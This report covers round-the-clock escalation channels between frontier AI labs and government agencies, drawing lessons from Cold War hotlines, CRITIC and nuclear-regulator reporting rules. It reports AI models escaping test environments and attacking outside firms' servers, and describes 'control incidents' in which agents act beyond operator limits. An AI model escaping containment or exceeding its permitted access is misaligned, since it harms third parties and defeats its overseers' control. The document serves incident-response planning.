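# Round-the-Clock Escalation Channels Between Frontier AI Labs and National Security Agencies

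## What an escalation channel is and who stands at each end

An escalation channel is a line between a company and a government agency that someone answers at every hour, and that either side can use when a matter cannot wait for office hours. The companies are frontier labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Suppose one of them finds at 3 a.m. on a Sunday that a model it was testing has escaped its test environment and attacked an outside firm's servers. The engineer on call has a screen of alerts and a list of colleagues' phone numbers, but needs to know which agency to call, who will answer, and whether that person can do anything before Monday. Both sides also need a way to prove the time of the call, in case a court later asks when the lab told the government.

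Cases like this have already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). One of the victims was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download. Many researchers at the labs think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the same months.

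### The four jobs

An escalation channel has to reach someone, establish who is speaking, get a decision and leave a record. Governments already run emergency lines for cyberattacks, which work fairly well for reaching someone but less consistently for the other three tasks.

An escalation channel has to work even when the caller's own systems do not, so a published number is not enough. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that helps organisations under cyberattack, can be contacted around the clock, and NCSC (2018) warned victims not to report over a compromised network. A route that does not depend on the affected systems is called out-of-band. A lab whose model has been moving through its internal network cannot assume that its email is safe.

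Verifying a caller's identity is a problem at both ends. NCSC's *Contact us* page tells people to hang up on anyone claiming to be from NCSC who asks for payment or financial details, and to check the contact through a verification service. This protects the company but doesn't help a government officer who gets a call at 3 a.m. from a stranger claiming to speak for a lab and asking for another firm's servers to be taken offline.

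A duty officer then has to decide what to do. This person must answer at a given hour and has the authority to pass the matter upward. The NCSC monitors its incident form 24 hours a day and has a watch officer get back to the sender, according to the Local Government Association's *Reporting to the NCSC*, a guide for English councils. That is decent service for a council with a ransomware infection, but a lab with a model loose in someone else's network also wants to know when the officer will reply. Passing the report on to senior officials is a separate task. CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, was still working on it in November 2026, when it issued staff guidance on what those officials need to know about major risks, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*.

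Of a channel's jobs, keeping a record gets the least attention on existing lines. *CISA Releases New Incident Reporting Portal*, from WaterISAC, which passes security warnings among US water utilities, lists what a utility should include when it contacts CISA: the date, time and place of the incident, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment, the organisation's name and a point of contact, meaning the person or desk that will take urgent messages about the incident. The list is sensible for getting help, but it doesn't include when the utility noticed the incident or when it got through to CISA. The engineer's lab would want a receipt, a signed and timed acknowledgement that both sides keep.

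### Sharing, reporting and response

People in AI policy often use several terms for the flow of safety information interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier labs, tried to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

Information sharing, in the Forum's sense, is continuous and runs in every direction. Labs, researchers and governments voluntarily exchange findings before anything has gone wrong, so it depends on trust. The Forum's example is an agreement its member firms signed in March 2025, under which Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has happened. It goes one way, usually from company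 to government, within a fixed window, and usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it in real time, led by the developer's technical, legal and security teams.

An escalation channel is separate from all of these, though connected to each. A response team uses it to get outside help, and the government may first hear through it of something that later becomes a formal report. Confusing the channel with reporting is especially harmful. The Forum objects to deadlines that require a finished analysis of causes, because they lead to unreliable reports or make impossible demands on the reporter. But the Local Government Association's guide tells councils not to delay a report while they wait for confirmation. Both are right if the call and the report are separate. A lab can say "We think our model is inside this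 firm's servers and we don't yet know how it got there" in ten seconds, without any analysis, and explain the causes days later.

Escalation calls are hard to keep legally separate from formal reports. The Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. The same concern applies to a phone call, and a company's lawyer will probably raise it first. So a lab needs to know beforehand whether calling the duty officer counts as notifying the government under the reporting laws that several jurisdictions passed between 2023 and 2026. In the United States this is partly unsettled, because the rule that would require critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents was awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

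The Forum also points out that a mechanism for receiving reports does not give the recipient the capacity to act on them. A government could have an excellent reporting form but no one on duty at night to respond.

### Who might answer in the United States

Four American agencies could plausibly be the right one for the engineer to call: CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

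*United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a directive by President Obama also known as PPD-41, set the basic division of labour for significant cyber incidents. The FBI leads the threat response, which means investigating, collecting evidence and working out who was responsible. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) leads the asset response through an operations centre that later became part of CISA, giving victims technical help to protect and restore their systems. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. A DHS fact sheet on the directive compares a cyber incident to arson, with the DHS centre as the firefighter and the FBI as the police. It also acknowledges that no single agency has all the authority and expertise to deal with a significant incident.

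On paper this should matter little to the caller, because the directive obliges whichever federal agency hears first to notify the others rapidly. In practice there are many places to report. CISA takes incident reports at any hour by email or on 1-844-Say-CISA. WaterISAC gives its members another number for what it calls CISA's 24/7 operations centre. CISA's *Contact Us* page lists a third, for incidents at critical infrastructure that have already happened, and advises calling 911 or the local FBI office in a security emergency. The FBI-led task force on cyber investigations has its own round-the-clock command centre, CyWatch, and CISA has advised organisations to set up a contact at their local FBI field office before they need one. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Reporting Cybercrime* also lists the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations. For 911 call centres that are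 themselves under attack, CISA's *Reporting a Cyber Incident* lists CISA, an FBI field office, the FBI's online complaint centre and a state "fusion center" for threat information.

All these lines are designed for calls from victims. DHS uses the term "affected entities" for victims and other organisations directly hit by an incident, and federal responders exist to help them. The lab in the example would instead be calling to report its own software, which caused the incident.

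*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the government guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.) "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to act. Three of the guidance's ten voluntary practices concern telling others about an incident: coordinate with affected parties, notify government, and share information publicly.

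That definition leaves out many incidents a lab might need to report. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is not a control incident, and neither is an outsider tricking the model into attacking someone. The FBI would want to hear about the theft, and if a foreign state is behind it, the NSA, which collects foreign signals intelligence, may know the most about it. The right agency therefore depends on whether an outsider was steering the model, which the engineer calling at 3 a.m. doesn't know. Choosing a single number to call is hard because it seems to require the result of an investigation that has not begun. The sensible solution is a desk that takes the call without that answer and sorts the report by severity and by who must act.

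CAISI seems a natural home for such a desk because its staff know the models and the people who build them, but its listed tasks don't include answering emergencies. In May 2026 NIST announced testing agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and described the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the US government. That contact is for testing, joint research and best practice, and none of the six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* involves responding to an emergency. (The longer name follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) recounts, but CAISI is still the more familiar abbreviation.) The NSA has also set up a centre for AI security,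 which NSA (2026) announced as a co-author of the October practices, but writing guidance can be done during working hours.

CISA has a night desk, but the agency has shrunk. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, have been fired or have quit since President Trump took office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). The acting director planned to hire about 300. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that some outside experts doubted in November that the agency could still do its job. It had dropped six kinds of free security assessment in August, and its nominated director, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, was only reaching a Senate hearing that month. This doesn't prove that calls go unanswered on a Sunday, but it makes it less likely that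 whoever answers has a colleague nearby who understands AI agents.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sketched a way to combine these strengths. DHS would lead preparations for AI emergencies because it already coordinates across power, water and other sectors. A body such as CAISI would receive sensitive information from the labs and pass it to an agency like DHS that can protect it and act on it. CSET also suggested that the Frontier Model Forum could serve as a contact point for national security agencies. But the Forum's sharing agreement does not cover xAI, for example, and the Forum said in slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop that it is not involved in mandatory reporting. A larger problem is that every extra relay between lab and agency adds a point where a message can be delayed.

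### Who might answer in the United Kingdom

Britain has fewer points of contact. The NCSC says its incident team sorts incoming cases, sets the response across government and supports the victim directly. In *Incident management*, the NCSC offers to handle a victim's dealings with the rest of government. It also promises not to pass details to regulators without the victim's consent, which removes some of the lawyer's worry. Victims may still have to notify several bodies, and the NCSC's *Report a Cyber Incident* includes a tool to help them find out which.

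In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI for the government, knows more about the models than the NCSC does. An NCSC watch officer is used to ransomware, but may need help from AISI with a report that a model has been writing its own attack code and leaving copies behind. Britain's difficulty is therefore less about which number to publish than about whether the NCSC can reach AISI staff at any hour.

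### Six moments in an incident

Disputes about who knew what tend to depend on six moments. The event starts, something or someone detects a sign of it, and the organisation becomes aware, meaning that a law or a later inquiry will treat it as having known from then on. The organisation then notifies an authority, the authority acknowledges the message, and somebody takes an action that limits the harm. The table gives invented times for these moments in the 3 a.m. case, first for a lab with no channel and then for a lab with a good one.

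| Moment | What happens | No channel | Gap | With a channel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The model first logs in to the outside firm's server | Sat 21:10 | | Sat 21:10 | |
| Detection | The lab's monitoring software raises an alert | Sun 02:20 | 5 h 10 min | Sun 02:20 | 5 h 10 min |
| Awareness | The engineer confirms what the model has done | 03:00 | 40 min | 03:00 | 40 min |
| Notification | The lab gets through to an agency | 05:15 | 2 h 15 min | 03:10 | 10 min |
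| Acknowledgement | An officer checks the caller and confirms receipt | 05:50 | 35 min | 03:15 | 5 min |
| Action | The firm's administrator removes what the model left behind | 07:30 | 1 h 40 min | 04:15 | 1 h |

The lab can stop its own model without permission as soon as the engineer understands the alert. It calls the agency because the model has left a program running on the firm's server. Only the firm can remove the program, and the lab doesn't know whom to contact there. Without a channel, the agency takes 40 minutes to find an official authorized to approve the contact and an hour to find the firm's administrator. A channel saves the 40 minutes because the duty officer already has that authority, but finding the administrator still takes an hour.

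From first login to clean-up, the incident lasts 10 hours 20 minutes without a channel and 7 hours 5 minutes with one. Even a channel that removed all delay from the steps it governs would leave 6 hours 50 minutes. Half of the original total is the gap before detection, which a phone line between the lab and the government does not shorten. If the lab's monitors had raised the alert ten minutes after the first login, the incident without a channel would last 5 hours 20 minutes, and the steps a channel governs would make up about two thirds of it. A slow call therefore accounts for a larger share of the incident at a lab with good monitoring.

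Most reporting deadlines run from awareness, and people will argue about when awareness begins. In the example it could be 02:20, when software raised the alert, or 03:00, when a person understood it. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that labs had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, Johnson reported. When an AI system does the monitoring, a lab can argue that it was unaware until a person read the alert, and a regulator can argue that the lab was aware as soon as the system it chose detected the problem. The difference is only forty minutes in the example, but it is more than two days when an alert sits in a queue from Friday evening to Monday morning.

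A channel can shorten the gap before detection only if calls also go from government to lab. Say the outside firm notices strange logins at 23:30 on Saturday and rings CyWatch, and the FBI traces the traffic to the lab's addresses within the hour. If the FBI has a night number for the lab, the engineer hears at 00:30 instead of 02:20. The government may well be the first to learn of stolen weights, because an intelligence agency can come across the copy abroad while the lab's logs look normal. To take such calls, the lab needs its own duty officer who is awake and able to stop a test. Under the October guidance, company executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, so the officer also needs an executive's home number.

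## 1963 to 2023: Hotlines between governments

Governments needed round-the-clock channels decades before AI labs did, because they feared starting a nuclear war by mistake. In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. For 13 days President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained without a direct line. Messages went over commercial circuits to the two embassies, and coding, translation and delivery often took hours, according to a 1963 press account reprinted by the history blog Dead Presidents Daily (2007). The two leaders also used go-betweens, who sometimes met at midnight in a bar or restaurant, as the Associated Press' *Hot Line* (1985) recounts.

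*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct link to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested it to American officials. Washington formally proposed a link in April 1962, but the talks stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis showed both sides the danger of slow messages. They signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August.

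### How the 1963 link worked

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was originally proposed as a telephone, but the negotiators chose teletype, which prints typed messages at the far end, so there was never a red telephone. They worried that leaders talking under stress would be hasty or emotional, or that an interpreter would get a phrase wrong. Typed text gave each side time to think and consult. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so neither government had to trust a translator with its outgoing words. Text also leaves a copy at each end, which is why Simon and Simon could later reconstruct a crisis almost to the minute.

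The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as the backup. A farmer ploughing a field in Finland once cut the cable, and so did a manhole fire near Baltimore. Originally, operators had to switch to radio when the cable failed. After satellites came into use in 1978, every message went over two satellite circuits and the old system at once.

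Each government prepared the code tapes for its own outgoing messages and gave copies to the other's embassy. The tapes kept messages private and helped confirm who sent them, because only someone holding Moscow's tape could send a message that Washington's machine would decode into readable Russian. They did not stop an impostor inside either government, so before sending anything in the president's name, the officer in charge at the Pentagon locked the door and phoned the White House to validate the message.

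The Pentagon sent a test message over the hotline every even hour and Moscow sent one every odd hour, around the clock. An operator who received nothing at the expected time knew that something had broken. The texts avoided politics. The Americans sent the rules of golf, which the Soviets did not play, so the message tested their translators as well as the circuit. The people did need testing, since Moscow's first test reply in 1963 was unintelligible to the American operators, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*.

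### The line in the 1967 war

The first real message was official notice to Moscow that Kennedy had been assassinated, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. President Lyndon Johnson and Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin exchanged 19 short messages in six days.

The line worked best on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked an American communications ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake. Johnson sent carrier planes to investigate. The Soviet fleet nearby could have mistaken the flights for an American entry into the war, so he explained them to Kosygin over the hotline. Kosygin, who had not heard of the attack, passed the explanation to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

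Two days later Kosygin sent an ultimatum on the same line. Israel was advancing into Syria, and he wrote that unless the fighting stopped, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military". Six messages followed in little more than three hours. The Americans made no counter-threat on the line, though Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria. They reported that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and did not intend to take Damascus, and the fighting ended. Simon and Simon give most of the credit to the level-headed American reaction rather than to the line itself.

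The hotline's speed also exposed how slow the ordinary diplomatic channels were. On 6 June Johnson's reply to Kosygin reached Moscow at 18:43, after the two countries' UN ambassadors had begun negotiating in New York. The American ambassador had to tell his Soviet counterpart what Johnson had written. Soviet diplomats were so far behind that a deputy foreign minister rang New York on an open line to say that new instructions were coming. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline is a poor channel for negotiation and loses much of its value when the ordinary channels behind it cannot keep up. A lab that reaches a duty officer in ten minutes would have the same trouble if the officer's colleagues at other agencies did not read their email until the next working day.

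### Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Leaders rarely have a reason to use a hotline, so its operators get little practice beyond tests. On 15 September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a busier kind of channel, a pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, with one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the centers to help manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine, but the centers that the governments built mainly deliver the notices that arms control treaties require, such as warnings of missile launches.

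The American center runs three eight-hour shifts, and the agreement requires a Russian-speaking watch officer on each, according to the NRRC's description. Watch officers work from written procedures. If a message is urgent, they phone the military and intelligence agencies before they finish preparing the electronic version.

Each kind of notice has a fixed format, with standard wording in a standard order, so drafters are less likely to leave things out and receivers can translate it quickly, sometimes by computer. Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out that formats also settle who must approve a message. The notices are in effect authorized in advance, so nobody has to find a senior official before sending one. A lab and an agency could agree on a similar short form for reporting that the lab's model is inside another company's systems.

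Routine traffic keeps the staff in practice. The centers exchanged 1,800 messages in their first year. In 2022, New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, accounted for 1,182 outgoing and 891 incoming notices, or almost six a day. Staff also contacted each other every two hours to test the line. Hammer (2023) reported in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia* that after Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, American officials expected its notices to fall below a tenth of their 2019 number. Both sides kept their desks staffed anyway. New START expired in February 2026, but Russian officials still say they are committed to launch notifications and crisis communication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

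On September 11, 2001, the center carried a message that no format covered. The United States was raising its military alert level and wanted Moscow to know that Russia was not the reason. The military link in the Pentagon was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent the message through the center. It got through partly because the center was in another building and did not depend on the Pentagon's equipment.

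### CRITIC: getting a warning to the president

Several offices may stand between the duty officer who takes a call and the person who can decide how to respond. The United States built a system called CRITIC, short for "critical information", to carry urgent intelligence past such offices. NSA's *Did Anyone Tell the President?* lists the failures that led to it. An NSA alert about the Suez war in 1956 took seven hours to leave the building, and President Eisenhower learned of the Soviet satellite Sputnik 24 hours after its launch in October 1957. In August 1958 Eisenhower accepted a target of delivering critical information to the president within ten minutes of someone recognizing it.

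In the US CRITIC system, writing a warning and distributing it are separate jobs. Under *Handling of Critical (CRITIC) Information* (1979), any US official could write a CRITIC and send it to the NSA by any suitably secure means. Only the NSA could then distribute it, automatically and to every recipient at once, and it took priority over all other traffic. The current directive, *Critical Information (CRITIC)*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, allows only intelligence community officials to write one. The directive covers cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. Under its rules, officials should send the message even if they lack confirmation or doubt that the event is serious enough.

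*Notes on the Critic System*, an article by Tidwell in a CIA journal, reports that urgent messages took nine and a half hours on average during a 1957 crisis. By the end of CRITIC's first year the average was an hour or less, still well short of the ten-minute goal. Some field officers wrote far too much, and one addressed a message to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff personally, so the general had to get out of bed and release it before it could reach the people who needed it. Tidwell also defended reports that looked trivial on their own, because only Washington could see whether several of them formed a pattern. The same would be true of labs, each of which sees only its own incidents.

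Fast relay doesn't prevent delays in issuing an alert. On September 11, 2001, according to oredigger61's *Chaos Theory*, a researcher's blog, NORAD, the North American air defence command, issued the first CRITIC of the day at 9:49 and the NSA passed it on three minutes later. The first airliner had hit the World Trade Center more than an hour before NORAD issued the alert.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed adapting CRITIC to dangerous AI capabilities. The NSA would run an automated system that sent warnings to the president and the relevant teams simultaneously, and government contractors would be newly allowed to write them. Regular drills would be modeled on the State Department's exercises, which aim to deliver a simulated CRITIC in under ten minutes. The proposal assumes that the US government has taken over development of the most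 advanced AI, so it does not cover how a private lab would use the system.

A private lab would have some trouble doing so today. Its engineers cannot write a CRITIC, and neither CISA nor CAISI belongs to the intelligence community, so their staff would have to persuade someone at the FBI, the NSA or another eligible agency to write one. The directive's definition also centres on foreign governments, organizations and individuals. A model that escaped without anyone's instructions fits that definition poorly, though the directive's examples include any event that creates a major economic or humanitarian crisis. The rule about doubt and the single distributor are the easiest parts to borrow.

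### Calls that nobody took

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy reconnaissance plane, which landed on China's Hainan Island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried to reach the Chinese foreign ministry at about eight on a Sunday morning. According to one recollection in ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomats, nobody was there. Prueher told The Wire China that the ministry was not accepting calls, which looks the same to a caller as an empty office. President Bush made 12 failed attempts to reach his counterpart, according to an expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

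Those were ordinary diplomatic calls. The two militaries agreed on their own line in 2008, but it was a procedure for requesting a conversation that gave the other side 48 hours or more to respond, according to The Standard. When Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, a Pentagon adviser recalled, the phone "just rang". Officials spoke about 24 hours later.

David Sedney, who negotiated the arrangement for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune (2023) that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When a matter was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing happened. The line therefore passed its test calls but didn't produce answers on sensitive matters. A better test for a lab and an agency would require the duty officer to make a decision during the drill, such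 as approving contact with a victim, because a cautious legal department could stall in the same way.

In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister. Most accounts of these calls come from Americans, but in this case China's defence ministry confirmed that it had refused, saying that Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. North Korea likewise stopped answering its regular calls with South Korea in June 2020, after activists in the South sent leaflets across the border, and again in April 2023.

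### Whether hotlines prevent crises

In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy called the first hotline a limited step that would help reduce the risk of war by accident or miscalculation. The Associated Press credited the line with more in 1985, writing that leaders had used it in four gathering crises to stop events from spinning out of control.

The evidence for that is thin. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in the whole Cold War, and scholars have ready access to the messages from only one, the 1967 war. Even basic facts are disputed. A historian told DW's *Ukraine war* that leaders never used the typed link for acute decisions and picked up a telephone in 1967, but the surviving messages contradict this. Participants' memories can also make the line seem more dramatic than it was. In the Associated Press's account, an ominous Kosygin demanded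 to know on 5 June whether the Americans had joined the Israeli attack. According to Simon and Simon, the actual message was vague, and nothing in it would have suffered from a few hours' delay.

Nobody can know how the 1967 Middle East crisis would have gone if the United States and the Soviet Union had relied on telegrams instead of their hotline. The two governments also left the line unused for more than three weeks as the region moved towards war, so having a hotline did not make them talk. Governments willing to install one may already be unusually keen to avoid a war, which would make hotlines look effective even if they did nothing.

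Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who favour more risk reduction centers, concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. Their case rests on comparing the September 11 message with a near miss in 1995. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry that it would soon launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar operators saw the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin put the nuclear forces on high alert. A notice sent through the Russian center, which was inside the defence ministry, would probably have reached the right people. I find the 1995 case more persuasive, because Moscow might have understood the alert on September 11 without being told.

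Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring the centers' performance by timing how quickly staff translate routine messages and pass them to other agencies. That would show whether a channel does its basic job, but whether it makes anyone safer depends on who reads the messages and how they react.

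## 1979 onward: The nuclear regulator's operations centre and how a permanent desk is staffed

At four in the morning on Wednesday 28 March 1979, pumps stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and cooling water began to drain away. The operators took almost three hours to recognise the emergency. Their first calls to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, reached an answering service because its regional office near Philadelphia had not yet opened.

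### The first calls from Three Mile Island

Bernero (1979), in *Task No. 5 Chronology and Status*, reconstructed the morning of the Three Mile Island accident for the NRC's own inquiry. The plant declared a site emergency at 6:50, told the state's emergency agency at 7:02, and began trying to reach the NRC at 7:10. The regional duty officer and the deputy director were both on their way to work when their pagers sounded. The regional office got the message when its switchboard opened at 7:45, 21 minutes after the plant had declared a general emergency, the most serious class. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated separately, could check this part of the account against the answering service's log.

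Once somebody was at a desk, the response moved quickly for a while. The region had an open line to the plant by 7:50, and headquarters began activating its operations centre at 8:05. But the line ran to the control room of the undamaged reactor, so people had to walk to the other control room for answers. At 3:56 that afternoon, headquarters was still complaining that it couldn't get operating information. A three-way connection between the damaged reactor's control room, the region and headquarters was set up at 4:34, more than twelve hours after the accident began.

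Other callers made this worse. NRC (1980), a report to Congress that drew on six inquiries, reported that the plant had too few incoming lines and no switchboard operator, and that the control room received many uncoordinated demands for information. A reporter from a Harrisburg pop station asked for the press office but was put through to the control room, where the person who answered said they had a problem and couldn't talk. The station broke the news at 8:25, and the NRC told the White House at 9:15.

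Bernero also found that the people at both ends of the line kept changing, so headquarters' picture of the plant was fragmentary and lagged well behind what people on the site knew.

### What the NRC built afterwards

The NRC first sent bulletins asking plants to call within an hour of losing control of a reactor and then to keep the line open. NRC staff later conceded that these bulletins did not impose requirements, and binding rules followed.

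The agency also installed a direct telephone, the Emergency Notification System, in every operating reactor's control room. Lifting the receiver rings a phone at the NRC's operations centre, where technically trained duty officers work around the clock. Plant staff don't need to find or dial a number, and the officer knows that the call comes from a plant, whereas a plant that receives a threat on an ordinary phone has no such way to identify the caller. A second network carries radiation data, which keeps radiation specialists off the first line. The NRC also used the second network for routine business so that staff would know how it worked and notice its faults.

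By September 1980 the arrangement still had gaps, which NRC openly acknowledged. False rings were common. General telephone failures had cut off several sites at once, and no adequate backup existed, though one region was testing radios. An accident at a typical plant would still have jammed the local telephone exchange. The operations centre recorded all its telephones, but most of the technical assessment happened in side rooms with no recorders, and the regional offices had none either. The recorders also caused trouble, because the law required a beep on recorded calls and each party to a conference heard a separate one.

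The report acknowledged that personnel problems had received less attention than equipment, and that a control room may never have enough people to both manage an emergency and explain it to the government. The NRC partly addressed this by having plant computers send it data automatically. Plants must now turn on this feed within an hour of declaring any of the three more serious emergency classes. An AI lab will face the same shortage at 3 a.m., because the engineer who understands the model will also be the one trying to stop it. With a shared feed of agreed logs, the agency would need to ask fewer questions by phone.

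### The one-, four- and eight-hour notices

The current rule, section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sorts events by how quickly the plant must call (eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, as of July 2026).

| Notice | When the clock starts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, emergency | The plant declares one of the emergency classes | Alert, site area emergency, general emergency |
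| One hour, non-emergency | The event occurs | The plant departs from its operating limits, as the rules allow in an emergency |
| Four hours | The event occurs | A shutdown that the operating limits require; an unplanned automatic shutdown; a planned news release or a call to another agency |
| Eight hours | The event occurs | Serious damage to a safety barrier; loss of a system needed to remove heat; a contaminated person taken to hospital; a major loss of emergency communications |

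The plant must make the emergency call immediately after telling the state or local authorities, with one hour as the outer limit. It must give the other notices "as soon as practical" within their own time limits.

On the first call, the caller must state the emergency class or, for a non-emergency, which of three categories applies. The caller does not have to analyse the causes. The duty officer collects the remaining details using a standard worksheet, which includes a box for anything unusual or not understood. While the event lasts, the plant must immediately report any worsening, any change of class, the results of its assessments, whether protective measures are working, and any plant behaviour its staff do not understand. It must also keep an open line to the operations centre if the NRC asks. According to the eCFR, new rules for advanced reactors that took effect in spring 2026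 include the same follow-up duties.

A lab could adopt almost word for word the duty to report what it does not understand. Engineers tend to hold back the confusing parts of an incident until they can explain them, but those parts mattered most at Three Mile Island. Pressure in the reactor was falling while the water level in one tank rose, a combination the operators had never seen in the plant or in their training simulators.

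The deadlines would have changed little that morning. The reactor shut down automatically just after 4:00, so a four-hour notice would have been due by about 8:00. The site emergency at 6:50 would have needed a call by 7:50. The NRC heard at 7:45, inside both limits. Somebody answering at 7:10 and an earlier declaration would have helped. Plants must now be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of their instruments showing that a threshold has been crossed. The one-hour limit runs from the declaration, so without this requirement a company would gain time by being slow to recognise an emergency.

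The rule covers news releases as well as equipment failures such as broken pumps because, according to NRC staff, it has two purposes. The agency may have to act, and it also needs accurate information when the public is worried. The four-hour notice for news releases serves the second purpose. Harrisburg's mayor learned of a nuclear emergency from a Boston radio station, and the regulator could not have reassured him if it had known no more than he did.

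The NRC has shortened the list over time. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) aimed to remove reports of events with little or no safety significance, and lengthened some deadlines. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, then petitioned to drop all immediate non-emergency notices, and the agency agreed in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) to consider the issues in its rulemaking. NRC staff found that eliminating some of the notices would save money without weakening safety, although local governments that rely on them would bear some costs. The staff expected a final rule to take effect in 2026, but the four- and eight-hour notices were still in the code in July.

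Ortega (2025) used the rule as a template in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, which proposed a similar duty for AI developers with a 24-hour limit.

### What outsiders can check

The NRC publishes the notices on its website, usually within a working day or so. Each entry gives the time of the event, the time of the call, the plant, the names of the caller and the operations officer who answered, and the part of the rule that applied. Anyone can compare the two times to see whether the plant met its deadline. Later updates appear in the same entry, as do retractions, which plants make when they decide that an event did not need reporting.

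The plant reports the time of the event, so an outsider can calculate the delay before the call but can't verify when the event happened. The time of the call is stronger evidence because the NRC's own officer records it. A lab may be unable to publish an entry the next day if the flaw it describes is still unfixed, but the two times and the two names could be filed immediately and published later.

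The tape at NRC headquarters started at 8:21 on the morning of the accident, 36 minutes after the regional office got the message. Bernero's team relied on logs and recollection for earlier events. They took the time of the general emergency, 7:24, from a remark in a conversation taped at 8:40. An important afternoon conversation, in which an NRC official warned that instrument readings could mean the core was uncovered, appears in the chronology as "2:00 ?" because the team learned of it from an interview. A desk should record every call from the first ring, without waiting for somebody to decide that it is serious.

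The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, runs a lighter version of the NRC's round-the-clock centre. Aircraft operators must notify the board immediately after an accident or any of a list of serious incidents, though the rule sets no limit in hours. Investigators need less from the call than the NRC does, because the aircraft has usually come down already and they have only to protect the wreckage and send a team from an on-call rota. That would suit a lab reporting an incident that is over, but a model still active in someone else's network is closer to a reactor losing water.

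### How many people one seat needs

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each. That assumes nobody takes holiday, falls ill or attends training. If leave and training take up a fifth of paid time, each person covers 32 hours a week and the seat needs 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people.

Overlapping three daily shifts by half an hour at each handover adds 10.5 paid hours a week per seat, which brings the figure to about 5.6 people. In practice, that means hiring six people for one seat and eleven or twelve for two.

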